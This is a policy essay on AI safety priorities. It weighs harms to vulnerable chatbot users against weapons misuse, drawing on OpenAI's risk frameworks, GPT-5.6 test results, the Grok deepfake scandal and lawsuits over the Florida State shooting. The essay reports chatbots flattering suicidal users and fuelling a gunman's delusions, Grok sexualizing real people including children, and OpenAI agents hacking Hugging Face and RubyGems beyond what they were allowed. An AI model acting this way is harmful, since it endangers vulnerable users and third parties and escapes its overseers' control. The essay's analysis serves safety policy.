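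A search like this will miss relevant work. Its terms include neither "suicide" nor "sycophancy", so a paper on why chatbots flatter people might not count, even though flattery is central to the lawsuits. The search also leaves out work published elsewhere, including at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite two studies of psychological harm from chatbots that appeared there in 2025. When they searched FAccT separately, they found broadly the same priorities.

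The count of 10 papers is unreliable, but safety research probably does neglect these harms. Even if the search missed nine of every ten relevant papers, the true number would be 100, only about 5 percent of the safety papers.

They also searched the technical documents that companies published between 2022 and 2025 with seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time they read each match to check whether it used the word in the relevant sense. Hate speech and discrimination featured from the start, weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years, and mental health received little throughout.

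This survey records whether a company considered a topic, so it counts a sentence of concern the same as a year of engineering. Its last OpenAI document is from August 2025, the month the Raines sued the company, and it therefore describes OpenAI's priorities before the suit could have changed them. It doesn't cover the new sets of tests for emotional reliance and mental health that OpenAI created in October.

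Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow the industry's priorities because the industry has the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They also point to regulation, customers' comfort, and the appeal of harms that are easy to recognize and quick to make progress on.

Harm that develops slowly lacks almost all the features that attract safeguard effort. Detecting it may require following one person across many conversations, which is difficult for a doctoral student who needs to publish within a year.

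These causes explain the work on biology less well. Few customers would be reassured by a chatbot refusing questions about pathogens, and dangerous biology questions are hard to recognize, as Anthropic's overly broad filter showed. Something else must be driving that work, perhaps pressure from governments or a sincere belief among staff that the danger is real. The industry's influence may at least explain why biology is so prominent in companies and less so at conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that academics often lack the data to study malicious use, so a small number of papers doesn't mean that companies are doing little.

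### Deaths that occur one at a time

Companies' own rules are another guide to their priorities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The April 2025 version focuses on "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

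A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If chatbots raised their users' suicide risk by 3 percent, there would be about 2,200 additional deaths a year on the baseline used earlier, which could count as "thousands" if OpenAI added them up. But no feasible trial could detect a 3 percent rise, so the risk would probably be excluded as unmeasurable.

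OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold, but its condition that the harm come from a single incident matters more. The company published the framework in May 2026 to show how it complies with the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI and with SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risks. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in losses, "arising from a single incident".

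An attack that killed 51 people would meet the threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident, but ten thousand suicides would not, because each is a separate incident. A threshold of 5 deaths would exclude them too.

The definition is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could include other harms. But none of its four categories, which are cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is about mental health. The closest is manipulation, which OpenAI describes as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". That might include a chatbot that turns a teenager against his family. However, OpenAI's examples are election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion, and it calls its approach to the whole category exploratory.

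Loss of control includes a model doing something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is also a crime in California, but it isn't on OpenAI's list.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse (Fortune, 2025). Its reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and quoted the old rule's highest threshold, a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief. But even the old rule would have done little for vulnerable users, because a chatbot that couldn't talk an average person into anything dangerous might still push someone who is already suicidal toward an attempt.

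There is a reasonable case for treating a single large disaster differently from deaths that occur one at a time. A company can change its product after one death and before the next, as OpenAI did after Adam Raine's, whereas nobody would get a second chance after an epidemic. But a company can only respond to deaths it learns about, and it usually has no way to find out when a user dies. The argument also supports separate rules for individual deaths rather than no rules. SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, is one such rule, since a single injured user can sue under it.

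These thresholds may partly explain why chatbots have a hard stop for weapons but a hotline link for suicide, a contrast critics cite when they call for gating. OpenAI's framework commits the company in advance to safeguards against weapons risks, but leaves its handling of suicide risks much more to its judgment at the time.

### Whether mental-health results can stop a release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports safety tests of two updated models, including long simulated conversations in which the user pushes the model toward unsafe replies about self-harm. In these conversations, the existing ChatGPT model complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.7 percent of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two new models, complied in 90.1 percent. The share of replies that violated the policy therefore tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. OpenAI called the decline in compliance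 statistically significant and released the model the same day it published the report.

OpenAI's reason was that it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the new model with real users. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so the live results are probably a better guide to ordinary use. The new model also did better than the May version, which had scored 85.2 percent. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

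The decision may well have been right, but no published threshold required OpenAI to justify it. OpenAI put safeguards in place because it rated the same models "High" for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity, but its formal ratings have no category for self-harm.

GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse than its predecessor on sexual content, where compliance fell from 97.0 to 91.4 percent. OpenAI pointed to an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, but for self-harm it mentioned only further monitoring. This difference is what we would expect of a company worried about embarrassment, but it's a single case, and ChatGPT already had other protections for users in crisis, such as safety summaries and trusted contacts.

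OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18, introduced with this release, are a sign of effort. They cover self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. But Mowshowitz, writing about an earlier model in *GPT 5.5*, observes that OpenAI's mental-health measures check only whether the model broke a policy. A cold reply that left someone feeling worse could therefore pass.

Mental-health results could still stop a release. After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including sycophancy, as grounds for blocking a release. The August release went ahead despite a significantly worse score on self-harm, so such a score is not enough by itself to block one.

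By contrast, cybersecurity results changed OpenAI's plans that same month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and announced that it was rewriting the framework. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, which meant Astra needed stronger safeguards.

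Both events that led to the rewrite were about computer security, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover suicide. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the protections for public releases were against "misuse and misalignment", where misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The new monitoring is designed to catch models that break out of test environments, though a chatbot that agrees too readily with a depressed user could arguably be called misaligned too.

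### Whether effort follows headlines

The argument for leaving headline harms to the companies assumes that companies guard against harms that make headlines. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's mental-health tests followed the Raines' lawsuit within weeks, and its expensive monitoring followed a break-in that made the news.

Biological misuse is the clearest exception, and evidently companies act on forecasts as well as on bad press. No one has carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, yet some companies defend against this danger more heavily than almost any other. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023, before any family had sued over a chatbot.

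If companies feared the headlines a future attack would produce, they would protect most against the gravest harms. That fear could support the premise, but it would undermine the rest of the argument, because the gravest harms would no longer be the neglected ones. Companies might still protect against them less than the public would want.

An outside funder could still have good reason to work on biological misuse, but the reason would have to be the size of the remaining danger, not a lack of interest from the companies. The best-defended harm may still not be defended well enough, since the Institute's experts eventually broke every system they tested, and 7 hours is not long for a determined group. Safeguards also vary enormously between companies, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files are public, can cheaply remove its safeguards.

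The premise is better at explaining what companies overlook. Slow harm doesn't make headlines, and OpenAI's severity thresholds and formal risk ratings don't cover it. A company that responds to bad press and forecasts of catastrophe has little reason to notice a user who is gradually losing touch with his friends.

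## Whether these harms form a third category

How people classify a chatbot-linked suicide affects how they respond. A foundation that counts it as a reputational harm will leave it to the company, and an engineer who counts it as an uplift harm will look for an attacker even though there isn't one. There are four plausible views on whether such deaths belong in a third category: they are reputational harms, they are serious harms to rank by size like any others, they are a distinct kind of harm, or two scales should replace the list of kinds.

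### Reputational harm after all

Companies have often acted on these harms only after they became public. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and Meta changed its rules for teenagers after Reuters published them. Someone could therefore define a reputational harm as any harm, however grave, that bad press alone can make a company fix. The label would help a funder predict which problems will get attention without outside money.

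But a company's motive for acting doesn't determine the size of the harm. If a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes only because a newspaper found out, the people who crashed are no less injured. The wider definition also weakens the argument from headlines, because if reputational harms can include deaths, calling a harm reputational doesn't show that it is small. Premise 2, that what makes headlines does little damage, would then need separate evidence.

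### Serious harms, ranked by size

Another option is to drop the labels and rank everything by expected harm. A death counts the same whether the person had been confiding in a chatbot or caught a virus that someone made with a chatbot's help. Anyone who would count one of those deaths for less should give a reason. Ranking by expected harm also keeps newspapers, which cover rare deaths more than common ones, from skewing a funder's priorities.

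A ranking doesn't identify a remedy, though. Suppose suicides and a small chance of an epidemic each account for 1,000 expected deaths a year. They would rank equally but need very different safeguards. A defender of the ranking can rightly reply that funders should rank projects, not harms, by the deaths each prevents per dollar, but people have to know what causes each harm before they can design those projects.

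### A distinct kind

The case for a third category starts from the different causes of vulnerable-user harm and uplift harm. In vulnerable-user harm, the user is the one injured, often without anyone intending it, and the product's design is part of the cause. Uplift harm comes mainly from capability. A model that answers biology questions more accurately is more dangerous in the hands of someone who means harm, even if every feature is well designed. The families suing OpenAI complain about flattery and other features that the company could change without making the model less capable. A company can therefore reduce vulnerable-user harm by improving the product, but to reduce uplift harm it usually has to deny some people part of what the model can do.

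Harms to vulnerable users have the same causes as ordinary product errors, such as bad medical advice to a healthy user. They may therefore belong to the old category of harms from unsafe products rather than a third one, even if vulnerable users suffer most from such products. Regulators set stricter standards for toys than for most other goods without treating injuries to children as a separate kind of harm.

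This objection is right that the category's boundary is unclear, but the category is still useful because a company that tests its chatbot only on average users will miss the replies that harm only vulnerable ones.

### The charge that "safety" has been stretched

Some critics object that "safety" already covers so much that adding harms to chatbot users would make the word meaningless. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how far its meaning has expanded. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Creep is vertical when a word comes to cover milder cases and horizontal when it comes to cover new kinds of cases. "Bullying," for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. The word crept vertically to include single or unintended acts, and horizontally to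 include adults' behavior at work.

Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health already included death and severe psychological damage such as trauma. They argue that AI safety has since crept vertically to cover moods and general mental wellbeing. They say it has also crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, such as a superintelligent AI that escapes human control.

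By that standard, counting a suicide as a safety failure doesn't stretch the word, but including existential risk does, even though many people who want effort moved away from headline harms care about that risk most. "Creep" is a fairer description of slow harm, at least when it amounts to a lower mood or fewer evenings with friends.

Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable users is one cause of the vertical creep, because an effect that is mild for most people can be significant for a few. But if a reply leaves most users slightly low and pushes one toward suicide, that person's injury is severe even by the engineers' original standard. Counting it requires paying attention to who is using the product, without lowering the threshold.

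The paper takes no side on whether the creep is good overall. A broad definition can push developers to say which harms they considered and for whom they think the product is safe, but it can also cause disputes. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complaining that a 2023 international declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti similarly asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. These are good arguments against treating every social ill as a safety issue, but they give no reason to exclude a 16-year-old's death.

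### Two scales instead of three kinds

The remaining answer is to replace the categories with two scales, how much press attention a harm gets and how severe it is. Rating each harm high or low on both scales gives four combinations.

| | Readily makes headlines | Rarely makes headlines |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | A teenager's suicide after months of chatbot conversations | Preparations for a biological attack |
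| **Mild** | Grok rating Elon Musk fitter than LeBron James | A wrong answer to a trivia question |

The argument from headlines works only if almost nothing belongs in the top left cell, and the table makes that assumption easy to check. A harm can move from one column to the other when reporters start to notice it.

But harms in the same cell can need opposite remedies. A mass shooting planned with a chatbot's help would share a cell with the teenager's suicide, although closing the account is a sensible response to the gunman but a poor one to the teenager. Severity is also ambiguous. If ten million people each lost a friendship or two because they depended on chatbots, the harm would be mild for each person but possibly enormous in total. The scale therefore has to measure total expected harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that for slow harm.

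A funder looking for neglected problems needs harms rated on scales of severity and visibility, while a company deciding what to build needs them sorted into kinds by cause. Much of the disagreement over a third category comes from treating the two decisions as one.

### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total at about three million, including 23,000 images of children. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the center took a random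 sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. The estimate for children therefore rests on about

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{23{,}000}{4{,}600{,}000} = 100$$

images in the sample. With a count of 100, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about who is a child, or about what counts as sexualized, could move it further, but hardly enough to make it small.

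The Grok deepfakes fit the definition of uplift harm quite well. Many of the users presumably meant to humiliate someone, and Grok let them do with one sentence what had taken skill or a specialist website. The Times found that Grok's output in a few days surpassed collections of sexualized deepfakes from other sites. Most of the people injured were not using the chatbot, so this isn't vulnerable-user harm. This uplift harm injured a great many people and made news around the world, so the two-way split would fail even if no chatbot user had ever died.

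The episode also suggests that a company won't always fix a harm once it is exposed. X restricted the feature on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform. British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (2026).

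xAI may not even have lost users over the scandal. The Independent reports that Musk told engineers to emphasize sexual features, and that Grok rose to sixth place among free apps on Apple's US chart soon afterward. The ranking doesn't establish what attracted people, but a company that gains users during a scandal has little commercial reason to remove what caused it.

### Child sexual abuse material

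The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. That was 14 percent more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The charity found more AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* describes one form of the harm, in which children report sexual images of themselves that they say someone faked or altered.

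These are counts of what the charity's analysts found and checked, so some of the increase may come from more searching. They aren't comparable with the 23,000 images attributed to Grok, which is an estimate from a sample and doesn't show how many were illegal.

Offenders who make this material with AI do serious uplift harm, but how visible it is depends heavily on the tool. Reporters could tie Grok's images to a date, a named company and millions of public posts. When an offender runs an "uncensored" model on his own computer, there may be no company for reporters to name, and they cannot publish the image or identify the child. Equally serious injuries can therefore become an international scandal or go unreported. Salience describes this difference better than any list of kinds of harm does. The plan to leave headline harms to companies also has a gap, since no company controls what people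 do with a model they have downloaded. In polling published with the IWF's report, 82 percent of UK adults said that the government must ensure such systems are safe by design.

Companies can also misjudge the harm when it happens on their own service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the risk reports that European law requires from X. In one report, X called abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports.

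### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors said ChatGPT had advised the accused man on where and when to attack and which weapon to use (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. A survivor filed another suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The Florida Attorney General says state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs.

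OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. In effect, the company claims that the uplift was close to zero, because a search engine would have provided the same facts. That may be true of each answer taken separately.

Joshi's complaint is about more than ChatGPT's individual answers. Joshi argues that ChatGPT "should have realized the combination" of the gunman's messages would lead to mass casualties, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The Durango Herald reports that Joshi also argues OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The family also alleges that ChatGPT fueled the gunman's extremist delusions, according to IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'*.

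If all of this were true, the gunman would have been both a malicious user and a vulnerable one. That is a problem if each case must fit exactly one category, but much less of one if the categories describe causes, because an event can have several causes, each with its own remedy. A chatbot could withhold tactical advice to address the uplift and decline to endorse delusions to address the harm to the user. Connecting warning signs across many messages would help with both, and OpenAI faces the same task with a suicidal user. OpenAI's defense is that it could not have known what the gunman planned, which addresses the claim about warning signs but not the claim about delusions.

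### Harms that nobody reports

Slow dependence is the hardest case for most of the answers. A man who gradually gives up his friends for an AI companion doesn't embarrass the company, so the harm to him isn't reputational if reputational harm requires exposure. It isn't uplift either, because nobody is using the chatbot to attack anyone. A ranking by expected harm can't include it until someone measures it. It fits easily in the third category, because the user is the one harmed and the product's design is probably part of the cause.

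The Hemingway Report gives a hypothetical case of another harm that would go unreported. A woman called Sarah has struggled for weeks and has nobody to talk to. One night she tells ChatGPT that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself. The conversation stops and a crisis line number appears. She closes the app and doesn't call, and the company records an appropriate response to a crisis. Ending the conversation may have left her worse off, but the transcript contains nothing shocking for a reporter to quote. A company that mainly fears bad press will prefer this outcome to a longer conversation that might go wrong.

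### The four premises after these cases

Premise 1 was that companies guard against what makes headlines. This describes OpenAI after the Raines' suit fairly well, but not xAI, which was still hosting sexualized deepfakes months after the scandal. It also doesn't explain why companies protect heavily against biological misuse that hasn't happened. The premise is best read as a tendency, strongest in companies that lose customers, investors or lawsuits when something goes wrong.

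Premise 2 is that what makes headlines does little damage. For acute harm to vulnerable users, this is false of individual cases, because the person in the story has died. It is unproven for the total damage, because the trials can't rule out an increase in suicide that would kill hundreds of people a year.

A defender of the argument could instead claim that headline harms do less total damage than the gravest misuse. That may well be true, and it follows from Righetti's central estimate of biological risk unless chatbots raise suicide risk a great deal. But this claim ranks the two by expected harm, and that ranking doesn't depend on what newspapers cover.

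According to premise 3, the most serious misuse makes few headlines before it happens. That premise was more convincing before 2026, when hacking by AI became front-page news. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The Next Web's *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (2026) lists incidents cited in the motion, including the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites.

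OpenAI's own AI agents caused those incidents, so the incidents weren't strictly misuse by a malicious person. But they showed the public and courts the danger of AI hacking before any catastrophe. Nothing comparable has publicly shown the danger of biological misuse, so premise 3 is now considerably weaker for cyberattacks than for biology.

The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that commercial pressure leaves people under-protected against harms that nobody can trace to a company in time to make it act. These harms include preparations for a biological attack, dependence that develops slowly, and abuse images made with anonymous tools. They differ greatly in size, so a funder would still need to estimate how much damage each does and how much of it a grant could prevent. The conclusion does not justify ignoring a harm just because it has been in the news.

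### What pressure leaves for outsiders to do

Press coverage can still make some outside work redundant. Suppose that a harm causes *H* deaths a year, that a project would prevent a fraction *r* of them, and that there is a probability *c* that the company would do the same work anyway. The project's expected benefit is

$$H \times r \times (1 - c)$$

deaths prevented a year. To take invented numbers, let bad replies to people in crisis contribute to 700 deaths a year, and let a grant to improve them prevent a tenth of those deaths. If there is a 90 percent chance that lawsuits will force the improvement anyway, the grant prevents seven deaths a year in expectation. Now suppose that 100 of the 700 deaths are of adults who use companion apps, and that the chance of their makers acting without help is only 10 percent. A grant that prevents a tenth of those deaths saves nine lives a year. The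 smaller problem is the better one to fund because nobody else is likely to solve it.

Pressure therefore changes which work is most useful, but more work is still needed. By late 2026, a foundation would add little by paying OpenAI to design parental controls, because OpenAI already has them and California law will soon require them. The foundation could add much more by studying whether people call the hotlines that chatbots suggest and what happens to users whose conversations end early. Other neglected work includes following users for long enough to detect dependence and testing smaller companies' products on adults.

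Outsiders also create some of the pressure on companies. The best-known figure about Grok's images came from a nonprofit that counted images in a sample. Other nonprofits test chatbots by posing as teenagers and help families sue. If funders stopped supporting such groups because companies respond to bad press, there would be less bad press and companies would face less pressure.

### Whether the two kinds of work compete

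People who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about vulnerable users often suspect that they are competing for the same resources, and in the short run they can be. Time an engineer spends on a suicide classifier is unavailable for work on pathogens. Political attention is also limited, and a legislature that has just passed a chatbot law may feel it has done enough about AI for the year. Fearnley and Habli point out that how "safety" is defined influences which risks get priority and how funding is allocated. They describe the word's expansion as partly a tool in "ongoing struggles over resources".

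Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but it still couldn't pursue every harm at once. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) began in January with X's duties to keep illegal content from users and harmful content from children. In October, Ofcom set aside the duties to children and concentrated on illegal content so that it could move faster, but only after X had closed a gap that let unverified accounts see pornography.

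One argument against a separate category is that much of the work on these harms overlaps with work on uplift, including detecting warning signs spread over many messages. Independent testing can reveal bad crisis replies as well as weak defenses against weapons requests. A ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech would also matter to both kinds of plaintiff. In the suit over the Florida shooting, Joshi argues that free speech does not shield OpenAI, and Character Technologies had relied on a free speech defense in *Garcia*.

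xAI's record is some evidence against a simple trade-off. According to heise online's *Media report*, insiders told the Washington Post that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen. If neglecting one group freed effort for another, xAI should have protected at least one group well. Instead, Grok undressed strangers in images, did badly with simulated suicidal users, and failed FAR.AI's tests of safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse. In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation. The size of a company's total safety effort probably matters more than how the company divides it. However, this evidence compares different companies, and teams within one company may still compete for the same engineers.

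Cooperation could matter most in political coalitions. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* quotes a single sentence from Florida's original complaint that blames OpenAI for aiding mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people into suicide, humiliating professionals, eroding users' critical thinking and addicting minors. In his September motion, Uthmeier asks the court to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT and to halt new models that lack independent guardrails. Parents' groups and catastrophic-risk groups could complement each other, because parents' groups have grieving families whom legislators want to meet and catastrophic-risk groups have technical staff who can explain how a safeguard fails.

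Such an alliance can also split, because a legislature can ban minors from chatbots without requiring biological safeguards, or do the reverse. Companies could also offer one side what it wants if it stops supporting the other's demands. The alliance is most likely to last where a single rule serves both groups, such as a requirement that outsiders test a model before release for both weapons misuse and how it responds to people in crisis.
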